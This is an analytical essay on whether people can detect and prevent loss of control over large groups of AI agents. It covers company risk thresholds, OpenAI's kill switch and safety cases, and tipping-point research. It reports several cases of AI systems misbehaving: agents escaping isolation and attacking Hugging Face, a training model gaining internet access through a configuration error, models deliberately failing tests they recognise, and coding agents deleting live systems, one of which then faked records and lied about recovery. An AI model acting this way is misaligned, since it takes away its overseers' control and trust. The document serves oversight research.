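People can also lose control for a few minutes because events move too fast for anyone to make decisions. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are almost inevitable in systems with two properties. Their parts interact in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step quickly triggers the next and leaves no room to intervene. A nuclear power plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others.

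Groups of agents can easily have both properties, because the agents can affect each other through shared files, prices or messages and can act within seconds. Adding safeguards doesn't always help. Critch suggests that people often patch problems in a tightly coupled system by adding more tight couplings.

The best-known example among automated traders is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which SIPRI describes as a 15-minute crash in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. Prices recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, a fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, which were in effect bets on the S&P 500 share index. The program's target was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

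High-frequency trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more. Their trading raised the total volume, and the selling program responded to higher volume by selling faster.

A simplified version of this loop has a threshold. Let V be the number of contracts traded in one minute, B the number that would trade anyway, and k the number of times each contract sold by the program changes hands in the next minute. The volume in the next minute is

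B + 0.09kV

The volume settles at about 1.8 times B if k is 5, and at 10 times B if k is 10. Above k = 11.1, it keeps growing until the program has sold everything. No program needs to malfunction for this to happen, and the owner of the selling program couldn't find the threshold by testing that program alone, because k depends on the other traders.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. But many individual shares kept falling, and some briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades. The explanation is still disputed, and US prosecutors later accused a British trader of contributing to the crash by manipulating the market.

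Nobody at the exchange had to understand the crash or react within five seconds, because people had decided in advance when trading should stop. This is the main lesson for control by design, and it applies best where agents meet in one place that somebody runs. Even in 2010, the halt covered only one market. The halt also worked because a five-second stop does almost no harm. This kind of safeguard doesn't help a firm that would need 20 days, or a society that would need years.

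Some organisations avoid accidents that Perrow's theory would lead us to expect. Starting in the 1980s, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Todd La Porte studied high-reliability organisations such as US Navy aircraft carriers. They found that crews trained constantly, checked each other's work, and let even junior sailors stop a landing if they saw danger. Critch agrees with the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that people building AI should learn from such organisations.

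This is good evidence that complexity and tight coupling don't make frequent disasters inevitable. But a carrier has a single chain of command, and it doesn't have to compete on price with carriers that skip the training. The research is therefore a better guide for a hospital that runs its own agents than for a market where agents have hundreds of owners.

### How much have people already handed over?

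Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, how much money they spend without supervision, and how large a part they play in law and policy. The number of agents, such as the 30,000 or so on Anthropic's platform, is a poor substitute because it doesn't show whether people still make the decisions.

Critch's production web requires whole companies to trade with each other automatically. The firms in the Australian study are far from that, since few of them deliberately connect their agents at all.

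OpenAI's response to the July incident is some evidence about dependence. The company shut down nearly all of the internal model's family within days, so it was clearly willing to accept losing those models. But this was a research model with no customers relying on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks used every day would be a harder test.

### How would this look different from a takeover?

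If people lose control through dependence, the evidence should differ from what a takeover would produce:

| What to observe | Growing dependence | Agents seeking control |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to stop | Agents obey, but managers give fewer such orders | Agents evade or resist some orders |
| Cost of a day without agents | Rises each year as fallbacks disappear | Need not change before the attempt |
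| Effect of better-aligned agents | Firms may delegate more, because they trust the agents more | The main danger shrinks |
| Warnings | Many small signs, with no agreed turning point | Failed attempts, or none at all |

A firm could test its dependence on agents by switching off those behind one service for a day every few months and recording what share of the work its staff completed. If the dependence argument is right, that share should fall from year to year, fastest in firms that have cut the most staff, and managers should start asking to postpone the tests. If firms delegated most of their work for five years and the share stayed about the same, the argument would look much weaker.

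The larger claim about states would take longer to test. If it is right, governments that draw a growing share of their revenue from AI companies should become less responsive to voters, and spend less on education, than similar governments that still rely on taxing wages. If voters repeatedly forced a government or an industry to take decisions back from AI, at considerable expense, that would be evidence against the claim.

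The two dangers may be hard to tell apart in the early stages. In the second part of his essay, Christiano describes systems that do seek influence, and he expects them to begin by making themselves useful and looking harmless. Obedient agents and rising dependence would therefore fit either explanation. A drill can't show whether an agent is harmless or waiting for a chance to gain influence, but a firm that keeps its fallback working can switch the agent off without knowing which is true.

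## Do the thresholds in company and government rules cover groups of agents?

Companies and governments already use thresholds meant to identify dangerous AI before it does harm, but nearly all of them apply to one model at a time. A few of the rules mention several systems, and since July 2026 OpenAI has added controls that can stop groups of its own agents. But none of the frameworks and laws described here sets a number of agents, or a degree of interaction between them, at which extra safeguards begin.

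### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold has four parts: a risk, a test, a level and a required response. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) sets one for cyberattacks. The risk is that AI makes it much cheaper to break into a typical company's network and cause deaths or large financial losses. The first test is a set of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. The level is a 75% success rate in any category. Meta provisionally rates a model that reaches this level as "high" risk and does not deploy it until testers have tried it on harder, more realistic attacks.

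METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes most company policies in similar terms.

A level based on the ten attempts in Meta's test can underestimate what a large number of copies could do. A model with a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt would succeed about 10% of the time in ten attempts, but almost always in 1,000. A thousand copies trying once each would do just as well, even if they never communicated. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time.

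### What companies test for loss of control

Meta's framework now also covers loss of control. Meta asks whether a model could defeat either of two means of control, evaluation before deployment and monitoring afterwards. It doesn't try to list every possible catastrophe.

The tests have two stages. In the first, testers check whether the model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional at least two hours, change its performance on safety tests when testers try to make it do so, or carry out a side task that conflicts with its main one. A model that can do any of these things moves on to harder tests, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer or bypassing a monitor without detection. If the results show that the model could contribute substantially to a loss of control, Meta rates it high or critical. Meta then requires safeguards before deploying the model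 or, if the rating is critical, before developing it further.

One of Meta's scenarios is close to a control threshold, because it concerns new capabilities appearing faster than the company can evaluate them. Meta suggests that a sign of such acceleration would be models reaching the top of new benchmarks within six months of release, in several fields and repeatedly over 18 months. This measures how fast AI is progressing, but Meta would also need to measure how fast its staff can evaluate models.

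Groups of agents get much less attention. Meta tests a model with the tools and software that people are likely to use with it, and "may additionally explore" how it works with other models. New agent software that makes a released model much more dangerous requires a new safety report, but the model's existing rating still applies after a minor change. If Tomašev and colleagues are right that a better orchestrator could suddenly make a network far more capable, someone would have to recognise that the change was not minor.

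Meta's framework does mention AI systems that replicate themselves, and people losing the capacity to oversee AI because it produces too much for them to supervise or because they have lost the necessary skills. Meta lists both as "emerging" outcomes, outside its thresholds, because methods for evaluating them are too immature. It also limits its thresholds to harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and leaves gradual harms to other company processes. This makes the thresholds easier to apply, but much of the slow loss of control that Christiano and Kulveit describe would fall outside them until it could no longer be reversed.

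OpenAI has two frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its main policy on severe risks and contains the cyber threshold that it applied to its Astra model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, has three tiers for loss of control:

- At Tier 1, the model completes complex tasks but deceives only in narrow situations when heavily prompted.
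- At Tier 2, it works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning.
- At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. It calls the tiers "exploratory", except those for AI that improves itself. They apply to models in public use and only "in some cases" to internal ones, although most agents in the July attack ran on an internal research model.

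Every tier describes "the model". A Tier 3 example is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". The agents in July did something similar as a group when they regained access to the software store after OpenAI had replaced it. The tiers do not specify whether what copies of a model achieve together counts toward a threshold.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic also assess models. Stix and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's 2025 policy covers abilities that could help AI systems "undermine human control", and Chin and colleagues describe it as a policy about what models could do. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, calls for stronger safeguards when "a model has become sufficiently advanced" to need them. One ability Anthropic tracks is automating AI research, which could speed up development beyond what people can check.

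### What laws and red lines cover

The main legal and international texts differ in how they describe loss of control and in what they require:

| Text | What is out of control, in its own words | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | "a model" | Developers assess and reduce the risk |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | "a frontier model" | Developers identify, respond to and report incidents |
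| US Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal | "an artificial intelligence system" | The Department of Energy evaluates the likelihood |
| Shanghai statement of AI experts, 2025 | "one or more general-purpose AI systems" | Governments and developers act, but nothing binds them |

The EU code's definition is narrow, but the code also lists collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider. However, it leaves developers to define their own risk levels. Although a developer can assess what its model might do in a group, it cannot assess every group that customers will build.

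California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates developers of frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Two common ways of setting legal thresholds work poorly for groups of agents. The first is to use the amount of computing that went into training a model. Meta, for example, counts a model as "frontier" if its training used at least 10²⁶ operations, though a model trained with fewer can also qualify if it is capable enough. Running a million copies of a model doesn't increase its training total. Four models trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations each would all fall below the threshold, even if agents built on them worked as a team.

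The second is the damage from one incident. OpenAI defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". If 10,000 agents each caused a separate loss of $200,000, the total would be $2 billion, but it would count only if someone recognised the losses as one event.

At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, a group of AI scientists proposed international red lines that would ban certain behaviour outright. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This rule applies to individual systems, but it would also limit populations of agents, since a system that can't copy itself has a reproduction number of zero. It would not stop an owner from starting 30,000 agents, or prevent those agents from coordinating.

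### What happened when Astra crossed a threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to its governance framework, the company has treated a threshold as crossed in such cases, even without direct evidence. After more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing each step. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September with stronger safeguards.

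Crossing the threshold therefore changed how OpenAI released the model, but didn't prevent the release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports a similar decision on 5 November, when OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix. This helps defenders and is a reasonable argument against treating a Critical rating as a ban.

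The threshold was less useful as a warning about groups, because the attack on Hugging Face happened before OpenAI designated its first Critical model, Astra.

Other companies have weakened their commitments to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. Six weeks later, Meta changed its response to a critical rating from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

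The argument for these changes is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But without a commitment to stop, the company must judge whether its safeguards are good enough, and it has a lot to gain from going ahead. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's 2025 policy, arguing that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't say how certain the company must be that its safeguards work.

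So far, OpenAI has paused training more in response to incidents than to capability thresholds. It has paused twice in 2026. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. The second followed an incident in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said that pause lasted 11 days and that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

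The July attack also led OpenAI to start rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company's new monitoring reportedly added about 20% in computing overhead.

### Why tests can misplace a threshold

A test can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold that lies beyond the test's hardest tasks. METR considers its measurements unreliable for models that can complete tasks longer than about 16 hours. If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, a model that could handle 20 hours of work and one that could handle 200 might both score "16 hours or more", and the company couldn't tell from this test which one had crossed the threshold.

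A related problem is that easy tests no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones once every new model passes them. Such tests help rule out danger, because a model that fails them probably can't do anything harder, but OpenAI notes that passing one does not prove a model has reached the threshold. When every new model passes, the company has to rely on harder tests and expert judgement. Meta's two-hour checkpoint may already be close to this point for the best models.

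A model's abilities can also change after the test, because developers find better ways to use it. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a one-time test as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. A safety margin helps, but nobody knows how large it should be for a model that will run in thousands of copies.

Test results are harder to interpret when models can recognise tests. If a model can complete 80% of a set of dangerous tasks, but recognises half of them as tests and deliberately fails those, it will score 40% and appear to be below a 50% threshold. The same can happen when testers measure behaviour. A model that breaks rules in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in them, will break rules in only 1% of tests.

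Meta tries to allow for this by keeping some evaluations hidden from the teams that train its models. It also treats a model as able to evade monitoring unless testers can rule that out with reasonable confidence. This is sensible, but as models get better at deception, the result will eventually depend on testers' judgement about what they might have missed rather than on a measurement.

Even an honest model may behave differently in use than in tests. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), based partly on 14 expert interviews, identifies the gap between laboratory tests and deployment as the main concern. Its example is a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was fixing a routine bug in December 2025. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. A test of its coding ability might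 not have revealed this risk, because the damage depended on what the agent had permission to delete.

### Could rules apply to the whole group?

Rules for groups of agents need someone with the power to enforce them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet in an open environment with no central authority. Most available proposals work best in the first situation and worst in the third.

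A regulator could cap how many agents a company runs together. The number would be easy to check but a poor measure of danger, since 10,000 agents sorting separate invoices may be safer than 50 with access to a power grid. Two companies could also stay below a cap of 1,000 by running 600 agents each and letting all 1,200 work together.

Limits on what agents can reach seem more useful. Stix and colleagues favour minimal permissions, partly because researchers still know too little about which capabilities lead to loss of control. They also recommend checking whether failures could spread through connected systems. However, agents may be less useful if they can't share files or search the web, and isolation can fail without anyone noticing, as it did in July.

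*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how OpenAI uses teams of models to test whether supposedly isolated agents can communicate. This is one of the few published safety tests of a property that belongs to a group of agents. It can show that a channel exists, but a team that finds none may have missed one. OpenAI has also removed live internet access from frontier training.

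If every agent carried an identifier, a website could tell whose agent it was dealing with, and investigators could trace an incident to the agents' owners, even if there were several. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that still need work. One objection is that a criminal running an open-weight model would not register it. Websites could refuse unregistered agents, but a registry could also let companies or governments track what people use their agents for.

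Identification is easier inside one company. OpenAI's *Control Room*, introduced on 9 November, tracks every research job that uses its models and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each job gets an identifier.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
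3. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room refuses, and the model produces nothing more for it.

If Control Room fails, every request is refused until it recovers. This is a big improvement on July, when OpenAI took five and a half hours after an alert to start stopping the runs. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitor triggers the shutdown. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the company has published no independent performance results, and that other parts of a stopped job may keep running. The identifiers belong to jobs, so if agents in 50 jobs start working together, OpenAI has to find all 50 before it can stop the group.

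Incident reports from several companies could reveal a pattern that no single company would see. Their main weakness is that a company can't report what it hasn't detected. OpenAI's monitoring appears to have improved, at least in its own tests. When the company replayed the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But a replay is easier to catch than a new incident because the designers already know what went wrong. The September incident, in which monitoring flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, is better evidence.

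Regulators also have to decide which incidents to count. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". If 30,000 agents each did this once every 1,000 days, their owner would have 30 incidents a day to report, most of them probably trivial. A narrower rule could miss small events that matter in combination. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, starting with normal operation. These would let authorities respond to weak signs without declaring an emergency.

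Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitoring body independent of AI companies. It would collect public reports of AI misbehaviour and look for unusual traffic to the relatively few firms that host powerful models. They acknowledge that public information can't reliably reveal a loss of control as it happens, and that agents running entirely on local machines leave fewer traces. Such a body would still be useful for open populations, where no single owner has a reason to watch the whole group.

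A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents.

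Safety cases suit groups of agents better than a single capability score does, because they can include the conditions of use. For example, a case might cover up to 500 agents with no shared storage. Going above 500 agents or giving them a shared folder would then require a new case, even if the model hadn't changed.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because complex new behaviour can emerge each time AI becomes more capable. A company would have little evidence for choosing a limit of 500 agents rather than 5,000. Two jobs could each have a sound safety case but become dangerous together if their agents found a way to communicate, so someone would also have to make a safety case for the infrastructure they share.

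## Can a threshold be identified before it is crossed?

A company choosing between a limit of 500 agents and one of 5,000 needs a way to find out where control would start to fail. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible. Some think groups of agents have thresholds that people can measure before reaching them. Others accept that thresholds exist but doubt that anyone will get a useful warning. Still others think control declines gradually, so there is no threshold to find.

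### Calculating a threshold in advance

Some thresholds are easy to calculate, such as the rate of approval requests at which reviewers can no longer keep up. A firm can also see that point approaching, because backlogs take longer to clear as it gets closer. Suppose a reviewer handles one request a minute and returns from a break to find 60 waiting. If new requests take up half of the reviewer's time, the backlog clears in two hours. If they take up 90%, it clears in ten hours, and at 99% it takes 100 hours.

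Tipping points in a group's behaviour are harder to calculate because they depend on how agents respond to one another. De Marzo and colleagues predicted fairly closely how many stubborn agents it would take to tip their groups of 50. Their results cluster around the line of perfect agreement between predicted and observed tipping points, and the averages follow it closely. The researchers call the correlation strong, but their main text doesn't give the typical error, so a reader can't tell whether a prediction of ten stubborn agents is usually within one of the observed number or only within five.

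The experiment's short settling time and small group size could also have affected the match. After each change in the number of stubborn agents, the group had only 50 updates to settle, or about one per ordinary agent if an update means one agent's choice. Groups change slowly near a tipping point, so the short settling time could have made the group seem to tip late. Chance fluctuations in a group of 50 could have made it tip early, so the two errors may partly cancel.

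A firm would also need to measure conformity strength and bias accurately. In the earlier example of 50 agents deciding whether to run a security check, with a conformity strength of 2 and a bias of 0.2, the formula gives a tipping point of about 20 stubborn agents. A true bias of 0.1 would lower it to 14, and 0.3 would raise it to 27. De Marzo and colleagues found that conformity strength and bias vary with the model and the pair of opinions, so the firm couldn't safely use values from another experiment and would have to measure them for its own agents and task.

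Counting agents may not be enough either. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more than its share can have as much influence as a larger one. Ten stubborn agents who each appear twice in what the others read have the same effect as 20 who each appear once.

This is still the best evidence that people can locate a tipping point before a group reaches it. But it comes from agents that had no memory, could all see one another, and chose between two short answers.

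### Why recovery slows down

Researchers might also be able to detect that a group is near a tipping point without a formula for predicting that point. They look for early-warning signals, which are measurable changes that are supposed to appear beforehand. The best-known signals come from critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances.

The security example shows why this happens. Suppose a few ordinary agents skip the check by chance, and then all the agents choose again. After that round, about 7% of the disturbance remains if there are no stubborn agents, 25% if there are 10, 44% if there are 15, and 75% if there are 19. At the tipping point, the whole disturbance remains and the group no longer recovers. Much of the slowdown comes as the last few stubborn agents are added, so the signal is clearest just before the tipping point, when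 the least time remains to act on it.

Observers don't have to disturb the group themselves, because its behaviour already varies by chance. They can measure how far it is from its usual level at each step and compare that with the next step. The correlation between the two is the lag-one autocorrelation, φ. It is about 0 if deviations disappear at once and close to 1 if they hardly shrink. If each step leaves a fraction φ of a deviation, the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its original size is

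τ = −1/ln φ

This recovery time grows without limit as φ approaches 1. The fluctuations also get larger, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. In 2012, Lei Dai and colleagues found both signals in laboratory yeast, whose populations fluctuated more widely and more slowly the closer they were to collapse.

### Did the signal appear in a community of agents?

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for critical slowing down in simulated communities of agents running on GPT-4o. Each day, every agent chose one of three factories to work in and received a share of that factory's output. Agents could also send messages, give resources away, attack one another or raise new agents. An agent needed about one unit of resources a day and disappeared if it ran out.

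Some communities settled at a stable population and others collapsed. Zhang and colleagues estimated the stable population and the lower level from which a community would tend to collapse. The difference between the two is roughly how many members a stable community could lose before it was in danger of collapse. The researchers then prompted about half the agents to reject a particular value. For example, they told agents that rejected benevolence to disregard the wellbeing of others.

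The recovery times below follow from the formula for τ:

| Value that about half the agents rejected | Distance to the danger level (agents) | Lag-one autocorrelation | Implied recovery time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 |

The communities with less room for losses recovered more slowly, as the theory predicts. Small differences in autocorrelation can also imply large differences in recovery time, which differs almost threefold between values of 0.985 and 0.958. But four conditions would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24, and both measures come from the same set of experiments.

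A more serious limitation is that Zhang and colleagues compared different communities and used only the runs that stayed stable. They did not follow one community as it approached collapse, so the results don't show whether the signal would have risen early enough to help. Across the whole study, runs lasted 46 steps on average, shorter than the 66-step recovery time. The communities also started with between 3 and 33 agents. A population still growing towards its stable level stays below average for many steps in a row, which raises the autocorrelation even if no tipping point is near.

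Zhang and colleagues also looked for thresholds directly by varying the share of agents that held or rejected a value. Some outcomes changed sharply between one level and the next. But the levels were 25 percentage points apart, with three runs at each, so the experiment could show that a threshold probably existed but not exactly where it was. The researchers warn that the exact values depend on the model, and they describe their method as a practical diagnosis, not a proof.

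Groups of agents produce data faster than lakes and fisheries do, which is an advantage. By a standard approximation, estimating an autocorrelation of 0.985 to within 0.004 takes about 7,000 measurements. Collecting them would take five days at one a minute, or almost 20 years at one a day. A firm could realistically collect five days of data, as long as it didn't change the agents during that time.

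### When do agents start forming roles?

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) offers a theory of a different threshold, at which agents that start out alike settle into lasting roles. The agents meet in pairs, and each decides whether to go ahead or defer, for example when both want to write to the same database. If both go ahead, each loses 1 point, and if both defer, each gains 3. If only one goes ahead, it gains 6 and the other gains 2, for an average of 4. Agents with no way to agree on who goes first average 2.5.

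Agents can do better by looking at each other's records. If one has often gone ahead in the past, the other can defer to it. The first agent then goes ahead again, which strengthens its record. Whether this feedback produces lasting roles depends on the loop gain:

loop gain = identity persistence × cognitive capacity × channel fidelity × schema strength

Identity persistence is how long an agent's record lasts. Cognitive capacity reflects how many observations an agent combines before acting, and channel fidelity is how clearly agents can see each other's records. A schema is a shared convention about who should do what in a certain kind of situation, and its strength is how much it influences the agents. Chance differences between agents fade when the loop gain is below 1 and grow into roles when it is above 1.

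Feedback enlarges these differences even below the threshold. In the simplest version of the theory, their variance is 1/(1 − gain) times what it would be without feedback. That makes it 5 times as large at a gain of 0.8, 10 times at 0.9 and 20 times at 0.95. An observer who knows the variance without feedback can calculate the gain from the measured variance and estimate how far away the threshold is.

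A group may have several conventions, each with its own gain, and a convention's roles appear when its gain reaches 1. Suppose three conventions have gains of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, and all three gains rise in proportion as feedback gets stronger. The first set of roles appears after a rise of about 5%, the second after 25% and the third after 67%, so people who see the first can prepare for the others. If all three gains start at 0.95, all the roles appear at nearly the same time.

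Puelma Touzel similarly distinguishes cascades that people can monitor as they unfold from avalanches that arrive without warning. He argues that people can tell which type is coming from fluctuations below the threshold. In the example, the three variances would differ in the gradual case and match in the sudden one. "Without warning" therefore means that no smaller changes come first, but careful measurement might still detect the danger.

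If he is right, a company that runs the platform where agents meet could also prevent a cascade by making agents' records harder to read. If this halved channel fidelity, loop gain would fall from 1.2 to 0.6.

The theory is illustrated with simulated agents that follow equations and has not been tested here on deployed ones. Puelma Touzel acknowledges that limited data and slow changes in the conventions would make the measurements less reliable. An observer would also need to know the variance without feedback, which may be hard to measure in a group that is already interacting. If the observer's estimate of this variance were twice the true value, a gain of 0.9 would look like 0.8.

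The threshold also marks the point at which lasting roles form, which is not the same as a loss of control. A team in which one agent always writes to the database while the others wait may be easier to supervise than a team without roles. Researchers would still have to show which roles make oversight harder.

### How early warnings fail

Experience in ecology and finance gives more support to the view that thresholds arrive without warning. One reason is that critical slowing down can show that a system has become easier to tip, but not when something will tip it. In 1983 and 1984, a disease killed most of the Caribbean's long-spined sea urchins, which ate the algae that compete with coral. Algae then took over many reefs that overfishing had already weakened. Measurements of the reefs might have shown their vulnerability but could not have predicted the disease.

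A group of agents can receive a similar shock. In the July incident, hundreds of agents joined the attack after one of them proved that it could extract data from Hugging Face. Nobody could have predicted from the group's earlier fluctuations when an agent would make that discovery.

False alarms are also common. In 2016, Sarah Burthe and colleagues tested rising variance and autocorrelation as warning signals in 126 long-term records of marine and freshwater species. In about one case in ten, the signal appeared and an abrupt change followed. In roughly half, the signal appeared without an abrupt change, and in the rest, an abrupt change came without the signal.

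Autocorrelation has been no better as a warning sign in finance. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues, also in 2016, found no consistent sign of critical slowing down before major stock market crashes. Prices tended to become more variable beforehand, but markets become volatile for many reasons, so rising variability is weak evidence of a coming crash.

Some of the apparent successes may come from how researchers choose their examples. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out in 2012 that historical studies often start with systems known to have collapsed. A system can also collapse through a run of bad luck, which may look like slower recovery even if conditions never changed. Suppose a signal appeared before eight of ten known collapses, but also in 297 of 990 systems that survived. Only 8 of the 305 signals, or about 3%, came before a collapse.

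Zhang and colleagues avoided selecting collapsed communities, but they measured only stable ones, which also leaves open how often an alarm is right. To find out, researchers would have to record the signal in every run before knowing how the run ends.

### When an update skips the approach

Early-warning signals work only if a system approaches its threshold slowly. This often happens in a lake, where nutrients may build up over years, but a company can change every copy of an agent in an afternoon. In Puelma Touzel's model, an agent that combines four times as many observations before acting responds twice as strongly to other agents' records. If an update made this change to every agent in a group with a loop gain of 0.6, the gain would rise to 1.2. The group would cross the threshold without spending any time near it, and even perfect measurements from the day before would apply only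 to the agents as they were before the update.

The company could approach the threshold slowly by giving the update to a few agents at a time. If the gain of a mixed group is roughly the average of its members' gains, it would reach 0.8 when a third of the agents had the update, 0.9 when half had it and 1 when two-thirds did. The variance would double as the gain rose from 0.8 to 0.9, so the company could stop in time if it paused to measure the variance. However, updated agents might respond differently to each other than to old ones, which would make the average misleading. And in a market of agents with many owners, nobody can make every owner release updates slowly.

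Sudden updates are therefore a strong objection to waiting for signals from agents already in use, but a weaker one to calculating the threshold. De Marzo and colleagues' method needs only answers from individual agents, so a firm could test a new version before releasing it and calculate how a group would behave. This would work if the model of the group was right and the agents behaved in use as they did in the test.

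### Is there a threshold to find?

Bollinger and colleagues describe loss of control as "a matter of degree" that varies in severity and speed. They reject the view, which they trace to earlier AI safety research including work by Stuart Russell, that a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or escapes it. They also regard loss of control as a property of the whole system in which a model operates. For example, people may check an agent less carefully as it proves useful and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Observers who watched only the agent would miss this.

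People who take this view can monitor trends without first deciding where control ends. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 observable traces and rate each by how feasible it is to collect and how much it would reveal. Two score high on both: user-published transcripts of AI systems being manipulative or ignoring instructions, and work that goes far beyond what a task requires or uses very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. Unusual network traffic to companies that host AI models would reveal a lot but is harder to observe. Activity at a pace no human could sustain scores low because it is easy to imitate.

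These ratings rest mainly on expert judgement. When Bollinger and colleagues published them in June, they noted that nobody had validated the framework on real incidents, because none had been confirmed. The July incident would have been hard for outside observers to detect, because the models ran on OpenAI's own servers and their requests would not have shown up as unusual traffic to an outside host.

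Bollinger and colleagues' clearest example of trend monitoring is the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Its researchers examined over 183,000 published conversations with AI systems and identified 698 credible scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, an average doubling time of a little over two months.

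That increase is worth investigating but doesn't show that AI systems became five times as likely to scheme. If twice as many people had used agents, and each user had become twice as likely to publish a worrying conversation, the count would have risen fourfold with no change in the systems. A better measure would be the number of incidents relative to the amount of use, or the results of the same tests repeated every month.

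A gradual trend also doesn't rule out thresholds. Imagine 1,000 firms, each with a group of agents that has a different threshold, and suppose 20 groups cross theirs every month. A regulator counting them would see a steady rise in the total, while each affected firm would experience a sudden change. The regulator's view of the trend would be accurate, but a firm couldn't use it to find out whether its own group was next.

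### What can a list of indicators tell people?

The Institute for Security and Technology also expects loss of control to emerge gradually, and its report adapts a method that US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. It separates indicators, which are behaviours to watch for, from indications, which are documented cases of them. The seven indicators are:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing a conflicting goal while appearing to cooperate
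- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get around controls
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing a goal that seemed right in training but is wrong in a new situation
- drift, or a gradual loss of alignment during use

Naming the evidence in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away each incident as it happens. The list is less useful for judging how close people are to losing control. The institute proposes levels from 0 to 5 but doesn't quantify words such as "sporadic" or "widespread", and it takes no position on the current level.

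One of the report's own examples is hard to classify. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database, created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The report calls this an isolated case, which suggests level 2. But it also finds three of the seven indicators in the case, and the agent caused harm and concealed it, all of which are signs of level 4. The right level depends on whether a case must meet every criterion for that level or only some.

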